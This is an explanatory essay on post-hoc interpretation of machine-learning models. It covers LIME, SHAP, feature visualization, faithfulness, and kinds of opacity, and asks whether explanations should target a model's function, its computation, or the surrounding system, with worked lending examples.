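# Should post-hoc interpretation explain a model's computation or any system that contains the model?

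## What post-hoc interpretation is and what the dispute is about

Post-hoc interpretation is the practice of explaining a machine-learning model after training, with a method separate from the model. Such a method, called an explainer, might return the words that pushed a text classifier towards its output, or a picture of what one part of an image network responds to. Researchers have argued for years about how good these explanations are. They also disagree on a more basic question, which is whether the explanations have to be true of the model alone or of the system that contains it. The model is the part that learned from data. The system also includes everything else between the raw input and the final decision, including rules and filters that people wrote by hand.

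A trained model is a function with many adjustable numbers. A lender's model, for example, takes in income, debts and payment history and returns a probability of default. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers choose the data and write a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the outputs match the examples well enough, but nobody writes the rule that leads from input to output. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

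In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that people want explanations even when a model is accurate because what developers measure, usually accuracy on held-out data, differs from what matters once the model is in use. One of his cases is a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could wait, patients with asthma would have lost the care that kept their risk low.

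Post-hoc interpretation can also help find biases that fairness metrics miss, because those metrics catch only the biases somebody thought to measure. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) give the example of a hospital that needed people to type patient data into a computer and accepted only candidates with programming experience. The rejected candidates would have had the same complaint if a recruiter's keyword rule had turned them down instead of a trained model, and the dispute begins roughly there. Sometimes the law also requires reasons. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the regulation as requiring reasons that match what the model actually scored.

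Lipton divided the ways of meeting this demand into transparency, which addresses the question "how does the model work?", and post-hoc explanation, which addresses "what else can the model tell me?" Someone who wants transparency builds a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree. Lipton distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, decomposable if each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if theory guarantees how its training algorithm behaves. A linear formula over thousands of heavily engineered inputs is neither simulatable nor decomposable, so it makes little sense to call linear models readable as a class. Models are also hard to read for different reasons, including secrecy and size.

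Post-hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy. Lipton added that his division is not absolute, and he warned that tuning explanations to satisfy an audience may produce plausible but misleading ones. Madsen and colleagues describe two camps formed around the division, one holding that only models designed for explanation can be explained and the other that black boxes can be explained too, though with difficulty. However, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treated "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. They cited attention weights, which many researchers had read as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on that reading.

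### Explainers that only query the model

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Suppose a classifier $f$ has labelled a newsgroup message $x$ as being about atheism. LIME first rewrites the message as a list $x'$ of ones and zeros that records which words are present. It then deletes words at random to make thousands of variants, runs $f$ on each, and gives more weight to the variants that stay close to the original. Finally it fits a small linear model $g$ that predicts the classifier's answers from the presence or absence of words. The weights in $g$ are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

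$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $G$ is the family of simple models allowed as explanations, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. For linear explanations the loss is a weighted squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

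Here $z$ is a variant, $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty $\Omega$ is infinite for any $g$ that uses more than $K$ words. Solving the problem exactly is intractable, so the algorithm picks $K$ words with lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

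The newsgroup classifier was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This was a useful finding that accuracy alone would not have revealed. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged two limits of the method. If $f$ is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, no linear model will fit, and an explanation in terms of image patches cannot express what a model does if it labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

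SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from the observation that LIME and five other methods all describe a prediction as a base value plus one contribution per feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only one set of contributions meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output (local accuracy), absent features must get nothing (missingness), and a feature whose effect grows or stays the same when the model changes must not lose credit (consistency). The solution is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players:

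$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\Big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $i$ is the feature being credited, and $S$ runs over every subset of the other features. $f_x(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ have known values, so the bracket is how much that expectation changes when the value of $i$ is also known. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Most models cannot accept an input with missing values, so SHAP averages the model's output over values the missing features might have taken.

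*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy program that scores film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good"; otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice"; otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good"; and otherwise 0. A review that contains "good" and "nice" therefore scores 0.7. If a missing word is treated as deleted, adding "nice" raises the score by 0.7 when neither word is present and by 0.1 when "good" is already there, an average of 0.4. Adding "good" raises the score by 0.6 when neither word is present and by nothing when "nice" is already there, an average of 0.3. These two contributions sum to 0.7, as local accuracy requires.

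The number of feature subsets grows exponentially with the number of features, so practical versions estimate the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP does this with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, except that a theorem determines its weights, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's by judgement. Both methods use only the model's outputs, so two models with identical outputs on every input get identical explanations, apart from sampling noise, even if they compute those outputs differently. Some SHAP methods do use more than outputs. Deep SHAP, for example, uses a neural network's internal structure to save time.

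### Explainers that look inside

Feature visualization needs access to the network's interior. The aim is to find out what a chosen unit responds to, a unit being a single neuron or a group of them, by constructing the input that activates it most. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the search as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_t^l(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f_t^l(x)}{\partial x}$$

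where $f_t^l(x)$ is the activation of unit $t$ in layer $l$ on input $x$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The search begins with an image of random noise. The derivative gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would excite the unit more; the algorithm nudges every pixel that way and repeats. Training adjusts the network to fit the images, whereas here the network stays frozen and the image moves.

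In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues (2017) found that unconstrained searches produce high-frequency patterns that excite the unit but resemble nothing in real life, so practitioners jitter and rotate the image between steps or penalise noise directly. Stronger constraints give prettier pictures but make it unclear how much of the picture came from the network. A single picture can also mislead. One unit's image suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues forced the search to return several different images, some had no eyes, so the unit was more likely detecting fur texture. A spoon with fur-like colouring also excited it. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Later work found such mixtures to be common, and by 2025 Sharkey and colleagues listed single neurons among the units that do not correspond to a network's natural divisions.

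Feature visualization was an early part of what researchers now call mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines this as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. This work can uncover strange algorithms. For example, researchers who took apart a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, found that it used Fourier transforms, which they recognised only in retrospect. Some writers distinguish mechanistic interpretability from post-hoc methods. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) notes this distinction but treats the two alike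 for its purposes, because a circuit diagram and a list of feature weights are both accounts recovered from a finished model. This discussion also treats them alike.

### Faithful to what?

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of its target. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, using an invented example. An explainer highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the explanations that look plausible, catch more of the model's errors and perform better at their task, even though every explanation is false. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies its target and will therefore be inaccurate for some possible inputs.

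The definition does not specify the target, and writers choose different ones. Jacovi and Goldberg take it to be the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues take it to be the model's behaviour on a particular input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) requires an explanation to help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match.

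When the film-review program runs on the review with both words, it looks for "very good", fails to find it, then finds "nice" and returns 0.7 without reaching the line about "good". SHAP's 0.3 for "good" correctly describes how the score varies as words are added and removed, but it is wrong as an account of the steps the program took. Even tests that look only at behaviour can give conflicting results. If the explanation is "nice" alone, it does perfectly on the test called sufficiency, because keeping only that word leaves the score at 0.7, but poorly on the test called comprehensiveness, because deleting only that word lowers the score by just 0.1. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation, and that anyone who measures it must first decide what the explanation claims.

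Oh and Jin argue that a faithful explanation describes the model, and that it describes the part of the world the model was trained on only if outside evidence supports it. We can therefore rule out the world as what post-hoc interpretation explains by itself. For example, "asthma lowered the predicted risk" was true of the pneumonia model but would have been a terrible basis for treating patients.

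One answer in the dispute is that post-hoc interpretation should explain what the model computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability this way. Their definition covers only the neural network and excludes even the procedure that picks a word from a language model's probabilities. The other answer is that interpretation should explain any system the model is placed in. Arditi argues in *AI as Systems, Not Just Models* that people only ever interact with systems, and gives the example of asking why an AI travel agent booked Hawaii rather than Bermuda. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) call for system-level explanations of software agents that plan and act over many steps in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*. In a conference position paper, they object that SHAP, saliency maps and circuit analysis explain single outputs and miss failures that emerge as components interact.

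The choice between these answers determines which tests of an explainer are fair. A lender might have a trained model that scores applicants on income and debt, plus a line of code, added by its programmers, that rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy. If an examiner runs SHAP on the model, bankruptcy gets a contribution of zero. That is correct for the model, but a serious omission in explaining the letters the lender sends out. The examiner could instead run SHAP on the whole pipeline, which would reveal the bankruptcy rule, because the formula doesn't require $f$ to be learned from data. Feature visualization can't be applied to the rule, because a hand-written line has no units to activate and no gradient to follow. So a test that includes the added rule may be reasonable for one explainer and meaningless for another, and the tester has to specify which system is being explained before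 anyone can interpret the score. Shanklin and colleagues specify in a footnote that they consider only denials made by the model and its threshold, and set aside any human who intervenes.

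## Transparent models and black boxes that are opaque only in practice

An applicant rejected by the lender with the bankruptcy rule cannot see the trained model or the hand-written line of code that contains the rule. People call both black boxes, but she would understand the rule at once if the lender printed it in her refusal letter, whereas a printout of the model would give her pages of numbers and probably leave her no wiser. The lender could make the rule clear just by disclosing it, but would probably also have to explain the model.

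A transparent model is one whose workings a competent person can follow by reading it. The usual example is a small decision tree, which is a nest of if-else questions learned from data. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, describes one that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. Anyone who knows how to read the tree can tell what it will return for any object and why. A transparent model can still be a black box to someone who doesn't have access to it or doesn't know how to read it.

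### Three reasons why something is a black box

A model is often opaque only because its owner withholds its contents. Müller (2025), in *Deep Opacity and AI*, calls this shallow opacity. His example is a bank that tells a customer "the system has decided" even though it could find out the reasons if it wanted to. He adds that this isn't specific to AI, since an institution can hide behind any kind of data analysis.

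In other cases the contents are open but too large or tangled for anyone to follow. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a model may have so many weights and connections that even a person with all the necessary skill may fail to follow it. Developers may also retrain a model every few weeks or months, replacing each version before anyone has finished reviewing it.

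The remaining possibility is that no human could understand the contents at all. Müller reserves the term "deep opacity" for this case, in which even an expert making every effort could not remove the opacity.

A model can be opaque in practice because it is secret, because it is large, or because its reader lacks skill. Disclosure, time, training or better tools would remove this kind of opacity. A model is opaque in principle only if even a competent person with complete access and unlimited time would never understand its contents.

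In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She used the term for functions that are either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. The first sense covers the bank's secrecy. The second is ambiguous, because people call a function "too complicated" both when nobody has managed to follow it and when nobody ever could. This difference hardly matters for Rudin's advice, which was to use an interpretable model instead, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether research on an existing model is worth the effort.

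Writers also tend to call opacity "in principle" too quickly. Wood and Rebera give three sources of opacity in principle: mathematics or natural laws that nobody knows yet, layers whose meaning humans cannot fully identify, and systems that rewrite their own code while running, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code ran. But somebody may discover the mathematics or laws, and an engineer could log every rewrite. That leaves the layers, and it is disputed whether networks contain any whose meaning humans cannot fully identify.

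### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity to describe computer simulations. Greif quotes Humphreys's 2009 definition in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent $X$ at a time $t$ if $X$ does not know at $t$ all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to $X$ if the nature of $X$ makes it impossible for $X$ to know them all.

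On this definition, opacity is always relative. The bankruptcy rule is opaque to the applicant but not to the programmer who wrote it, and it stops being opaque to the applicant once she reads it. Greif notes that what counts as relevant also varies, because people want different things from a model. Even essential opacity is relative to a kind of knower. Humphreys considered the possibility of a computer-based science that AI systems could follow but humans could not.

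Humphreys's definition leaves it unclear whether a short life is part of human nature. If it is, and every weight is relevant, a network with a trillion weights is essentially opaque to any single person. Someone who read one weight per second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to get through a billion weights and almost 32,000 years to get through a trillion. Under the test that grants unlimited time, the same network is opaque only in practice. The second classification seems more useful, because people can deal with length by dividing the work, writing software to search the weights or finding a shorter description. None of these would help with something that humans could not understand even if it were described briefly.

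Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, makes a related objection to Humphreys's description of opaque processes as too fast for humans to follow. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but anyone can check it afterwards. She also sets aside secrecy and lack of skill to focus on the opacity that troubles skilled people with full access. She divides what they might want to know into three kinds.

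Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the whole program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, with particular hardware and data. An auditor at the lender might know that the program rejects applicants who recently went bankrupt, and understand how the code does so, yet miss that one night the program read a corrupted file and treated every applicant as bankrupt.

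Hand-written code can lack functional transparency too. Creel's example is climate models, which scientists assemble from separate models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. To make the pieces work together, programmers add kludges, which are local fixes with no theoretical justification. After enough kludges, nobody can state what algorithm the whole program follows. So adding a component by hand does not guarantee that anyone can understand it.

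In 2004 Humphreys recommended that when some opacity cannot be removed, scientists stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel thinks this is premature, because a scientist who cannot have all three forms of transparency may still get the one she needs. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, algorithms discard all but 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. Physicists want to understand those algorithms to check what is being discarded, and they could do that without knowing everything about the code or the hardware.

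### Which properties of a network make it hard to follow

Søgaard asks what makes neural networks opaque, and he distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data produced its parameters. He then examines five typical properties of networks that other writers have blamed for opacity. He adds each property separately to a model that everyone agrees is transparent, such as a small decision tree, and considers whether the result would still be transparent.

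| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values vary smoothly instead of being on or off | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Outputs are not a weighted sum of inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal units have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training uses small batches in a certain order | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

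The argument about size uses film reviews as an example. A person can understand that a model classified a review as positive because eight favourable words outweighed four unfavourable ones. As reviews get longer, the number of relevant words grows past what anyone can keep in mind, even with a simple model that treats each word separately.

Nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque. The tree for boxes and cylinders is nonlinear, and so is an income tax with a threshold, yet both are easy to understand. Søgaard argues that instrumentality, which seems more serious, does not make a model opaque either. A network's internal units are mixtures of inputs that nobody has named, but scientists use such mixtures all the time. Momentum, for example, is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density, yet we can still understand momentum.

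Incrementality can make even a two-parameter network training-opaque, if thousands of examples adjusted the parameters in an order that nobody recorded. But how the parameters got their values doesn't affect how readable they are now. A random number generator could in principle produce an identical network without training, and the two would be equally easy or hard to follow.

Humphreys, by contrast, described deep networks in 2021 as representationally opaque. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains this as meaning that nobody can tell how such a model represents the phenomenon it deals with. This is close to what Søgaard calls instrumentality, which he thinks is harmless in small amounts. Researchers also disagree about training. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that a thorough analysis of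 the sources of training-opacity is still missing, and suggests that the cause may lie in intrinsic properties of the optimisation methods.

Søgaard hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque, though he admits he has no proof that size is the only source of this opacity. The hypothesis is hard to test because when a property that is harmless in small amounts becomes confusing in large amounts, he attributes the confusion to size. The small network that learned modular addition is a difficult case for the hypothesis. Researchers had to investigate carefully to find that it used Fourier transforms, whereas a decision tree with as many entries would have been tedious but straightforward to read branch by branch. The network doesn't refute the hypothesis, because it still had far more parameters than anyone can hold in mind. But it does suggest that two models of the same size can differ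 greatly in how hard they are to understand, depending on how tangled their computations are.

Wood and Rebera make the stronger claim that systems based on neural networks are opaque in principle as well as in practice. They cite Søgaard and Raleigh and Knoks (2025), *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*. The citation of Søgaard is surprising because he describes opacity in practice. He writes that everything a network does when it produces an output is explicit and "could, in theory, be printed out", and that complexity is the only reason people cannot interpret it directly.

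Wood and Rebera add their own argument, that a learning system determines part of its own program without human oversight. This shows that nobody planned the program, but people might still be able to work it out. They did so for the modular addition network, though no one wrote its algorithm. Very large networks may turn out to be different, but the argument for that can't just be that they learned.

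### What access alone would teach

The definitions are easier to judge against particular cases. Each of the four cases below assumes that a competent reader receives the complete model and nothing else.

A company charges landlords for each query about a tenant and returns "accept" or "reject". Its system is one line of code that rejects any tenant whose rent would exceed 40% of their income. A landlord could discover this rule by paying for queries on either side of the threshold or by running an explainer, but she could learn it in seconds by reading the code. The rule is transparent, and it is a black box only because the company keeps it secret. Even with the code, she would have to trust that the company runs the rule it disclosed, which is a matter of run transparency. She also would not know why the company chose 40%, and Müller argues that people who ask why a system rejected them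 usually want a justification as well as a cause.

Suppose a decision tree for judging applicants has a million nodes, is evenly balanced, and asks only questions with two answers. It has about 20 levels, so each applicant reaches a verdict after 19 questions. A reader with access to the tree can trace that path in a few minutes and give the full reason for the decision. But the whole tree has about 524,000 endpoints. Someone who studied one per minute, eight hours a day, would need about three years and would forget most of them. The tree is therefore inference-opaque on Søgaard's definition, which concerns why a model behaves as it does *in general*. This opacity is mild, because a short program could search the tree for, say, any branch on which a higher income turns an acceptance into a rejection.

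A reader who has a network's published weights can run the network, check its arithmetic and repeat any calculation exactly. She can also use feature visualization. But she will learn almost nothing from reading the weights about why the network gives the outputs it does. With a decision tree she could at least follow one decision, because each question is about something with a name, such as income. In a typical network, a single output depends on a huge number of weights at once, through intermediate values that nobody has named.

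Søgaard mentions that networks can generally be translated into decision trees, but the resulting tree can be too large to make the network transparent in practice. A direct translation has to branch on whether each internal unit is on or off, so with only 100 such units it could need up to $2^{100}$ branches, or about $10^{30}$, which is too many for a person to read or a computer to search one by one.

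Understanding a model's computation requires access to the model, but it also requires research that had not got very far by late 2025. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes mechanistic interpretability as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks, and as requiring a great deal of careful work by human specialists. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says that how to divide a network into interpretable parts is still an open problem.

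Suppose a credit score is 300, plus 4 for each thousand dollars of income, minus 6 for each missed payment. A researcher runs SHAP on this model with access only to its inputs and outputs, not the formula. The formula is short, simple and not secret, and anyone who reads it knows everything about how the model scores people. The model is therefore a black box only because the researcher restricted the explainer's access.

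She can even work out SHAP's answer by hand. If the features are statistically independent, learning the value of feature $i$ changes the expected score by the same amount whichever other features are already known. Every bracket in the Shapley formula is therefore equal, and the contribution is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $\bar{x}_i$ is the average value. Take an applicant who earns \$50,000 when the average is \$40,000, and who has missed three payments when the average is one. Her income contributes $4 \times 10 = 40$ points and her missed payments contribute $-6 \times 2 = -12$. The only thing she needed besides the formula was the two averages, which come from the data. Researchers do have a reason to set up such exercises, since a known formula gives them something to check the explainer against. But the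 explainer is not relieving anyone's ignorance of the model.

### Why readable weights do not make a network transparent

Some people reject the usual view that a network with published weights is opaque. McNeill (2020), in *AI3SD Video: Neural Networks and Explanatory Opacity*, finds it puzzling that designers call their own networks inexplicable. In neuroscience, people often take an explanation to consist of the mechanisms behind a phenomenon. A network's designers have complete access to its mechanisms, training data and training algorithm, so by that standard it is hard to say what they are missing.

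Søgaard also compares networks with people, imagining a doctor whose sleep apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses another patient with bushy eyebrows, nobody can establish whether the eyebrows influenced her, and she may not know herself. With a network, investigators could at least look at every step. This is an advantage, because they could also change only the eyebrows in the picture and run the same network again.

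*Deep Neural Networks Are Not Opaque*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that the matrices in neural networks are opaque. It points to a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin that develops a mathematical theory of how networks work. A commenter objected that we still learn nothing by looking at the weights, which seems right. A general theory may explain how networks learn, but the lender's applicant wants to know what one particular network learned about people like her.

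The reply to McNeill's puzzle is that a list of weights is not yet a mechanism. Creel notes that a mechanistic explanation has to identify a thing's parts and the causal relations among them. The weights do not come sorted into parts. Multiplying two numbers is the same step in a spam filter as in a tumour detector, so someone could carry out every step correctly without knowing which one she was working on. Greif makes the general point that the same elementary operations can model almost anything, and that different sets of operations can do the same job.

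*Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends that AI researchers borrow discovery strategies from the life sciences to find out how a trained system is organised. A complete list of the molecules in a cell would give a biologist an excellent starting point, but she would still have to discover what the cell does with them.

So a large network is not transparent, because no competent person can follow its working by reading it. But McNeill's observation counts against the claim that networks are opaque in principle. The weights and the input determine everything a network does when it computes an output, and investigators can examine both for as long as they like. The researchers who worked out the modular addition network needed only the right idea about what to look for, because no information was hidden from them.

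## Three things an explanation can be of: a function, a computation, a system

Someone with complete access to a network still has to decide whether she wants to know which output goes with which input or what steps come in between. She also has to decide whether to include the code around the network.

A *function* is a mapping from inputs to outputs. A *computation* is the series of steps by which a model or system carries out its function. A program that looks up products in a table and one that multiplies have the same function if they always return the same answers, but they carry out different computations. A *system*, as before, is the model plus everything else between the raw input and the final output. Models and systems both have functions and carry out computations, so a request to "explain the lender's AI" is incomplete unless it specifies whether "AI" means the model or the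 system, and whether to explain its function or its computation.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explainable system in a way that requires people to specify what needs explaining, the system it belongs to, the audience and the goal. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) drew on the work of vision researcher David Marr to separate a system's function from the steps that carry it out. For a system that scores loan applicants, *what* questions concern the risk score for each combination of income, date of birth and address, while *how* questions concern the system's states between those inputs and the score. Zednik argued that a bank teller who enters the data mainly needs to know the what, but an engineer who has to repair the system also needs to know the how.

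### A lender that holds a vote without knowing it

The next example is a lender with no bankruptcy rule that holds three yes-or-no facts about each applicant. $A = 1$ means the lender's own records show a past default. $C = 1$ means a credit bureau reports the same default. $B = 1$ means the applicant rents her home. The lender's model has learned to refuse applicants exactly when $A = 1$, and it does not use the other two facts.

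An engineer worries about clerical errors, so she adds a consistency rule by hand. If $A$ and $C$ agree, the model's decision stands. If they disagree, the system decides by $B$, refusing renters and accepting everyone else. There are eight possible inputs, and the table marks a refusal as 1.

| A | B | C | Do A and C agree? | Model alone | Whole system | Majority of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
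| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are identical, so the system computes a majority vote, although nobody at the lender planned one. If $A$ and $C$ agree, they make up two of the three votes, and if they disagree, they cancel out and $B$ determines the majority. The model and the system have different functions, because they give different answers for $(0,1,1)$ and $(1,0,0)$.

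But in clean data $A$ and $C$ always agree, so only four of the eight rows occur. On those rows the model and the system make the same decisions, and changing $B$ never changes the outcome. So whether the two have the same function depends on which inputs we count.

### What the Shapley values get right

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant with the values $(1,1,1)$ and we want to know how much each fact contributed. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several ways to apply Shapley values to a model, which differ in how they handle a feature treated as missing. It favors Baseline Shapley, which replaces the missing value with one from a fixed comparison input, the baseline. Here the baseline is $(0,0,0)$, a homeowner with no default in either record. The explainer switches the three facts from the baseline values to the applicant's values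 one at a time, in every possible order. Each fact's contribution is the average change it makes to the model's output.

For the model alone, switching $A$ always turns an acceptance into a refusal and switching the others does nothing, so the scores for $(A, B, C)$ are $(1, 0, 0)$. For the system, the output changes when the second fact switches, whichever fact that is. There are six orders and each fact comes second in two of them, so the scores are $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. Writing out the Shapley formula for $B$, with $f$ as the system's function, shows where its third comes from:

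$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[f(0,1,0)-f(0,0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[f(1,1,0)-f(1,0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[f(0,1,1)-f(0,0,1)\big] + \tfrac{1}{3}\big[f(1,1,1)-f(1,0,1)\big]$$

$$= 0 + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6} + 0 = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The two brackets that equal zero compare applicants who could appear in clean data. $B$'s entire score comes from the other two, which compare applicants whose records disagree.

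The equal scores correctly describe the system's function on all eight inputs. A majority vote treats its three inputs alike, and Sundararajan and Najmi require a method to give equal scores to features that play the same role and have the same values. But if the lender tells the applicant that renting accounted for a third of her refusal, she will probably conclude that owning a home would have helped, when it would not have helped her or anyone else in clean data.

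Freiesleben and König (2023) argued in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that explainers such as SHAP correctly describe some quantity, which people then misinterpret. But they objected to testing a model on inputs unlike its training data, because models that fit the same data equally well often disagree on such inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) had already noted in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that Shapley methods mix the input with the baseline. Some of these mixtures may be very different from anything in the training data, which they suspected would distort the resulting scores.

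The lender's case is slightly different, because the engineer specified what the system should do when the records disagree. If the bureau loses a file and an applicant is recorded as $(1,1,0)$, renting decides her case, and her scores against the same baseline are $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$. An examiner who wanted to know whether renting could ever matter would find the score for $B$ useful, and Freiesleben and König accept unusual inputs for debugging and robustness checks.

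The scores also depend on the baseline. Compared with a renter who has never defaulted, $(0,1,0)$, the applicant $(1,1,1)$ gets $(1/2, 0, 1/2)$, because both rent, so $B$ never changes. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this as useful flexibility. A lender could choose a baseline that matches the applicant on everything she cannot change, such as her age, so that the explanation includes only things she can change.

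Another version of the Shapley value avoids impossible applicants by averaging only over real applicants who share the known facts. Suppose a fifth of applicants have defaulted and renting is independent of defaulting. Knowing either $A$ or $C$ is then enough to determine the decision, so the two split the credit and the scores are $(0.4, 0, 0.4)$. They add up to 0.8, the difference between this refusal, counted as 1, and the average refusal rate of 0.2.

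Renting now gets a score of zero, which is the right thing to tell an applicant in clean data. Unfortunately, the scores for the model alone are exactly the same, so $C$ receives 0.4 even though the model never uses it, and the engineer's rule has no effect on the scores. In 2026 researchers still had to choose between these versions, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based explanation.

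### Steps that inputs and outputs cannot reveal

A competitor's model might learn the majority vote itself, adding up $A$, $B$ and $C$ and refusing if the total is at least 2. It would not compare $A$ with $C$, and it would have no added rule. It would give the same eight answers as the first lender's system, so an explainer that uses only inputs and outputs, as LIME and Kernel SHAP do, could not tell the two apart.

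Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a requirement called implementation invariance, under which two networks with the same outputs for all inputs must get identical scores. They reasoned that feature attribution divides credit for an output among the inputs, which doesn't depend on how the network is built. They also argued that training can reach different parameter values that give the same function, and that scores shouldn't depend on which values it happens to reach. The requirement is still in use, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that its method meets it. The rule is sensible for explaining a function, but a method that follows it can't explain a computation, because it must give the same scores to networks that compute the same function in different ways.

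A method that breaks the requirement doesn't necessarily explain the steps either. Deep SHAP works through a network layer by layer, and Sundararajan and Najmi showed what can go wrong using the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with all three values at 1 and a baseline of 0. The layer-by-layer method gives scores of $(1/4, 1/4, 1/2)$ if the program multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, and $(1/2, 1/4, 1/4)$ if it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first. Baseline Shapley, applied to the whole program, gives each input $1/3$ in both cases. The layer-by-layer scores change with the order of multiplication, but a reader who sees only that $x_3$ got $1/2$ would probably conclude, wrongly, that $x_3$ matters more.

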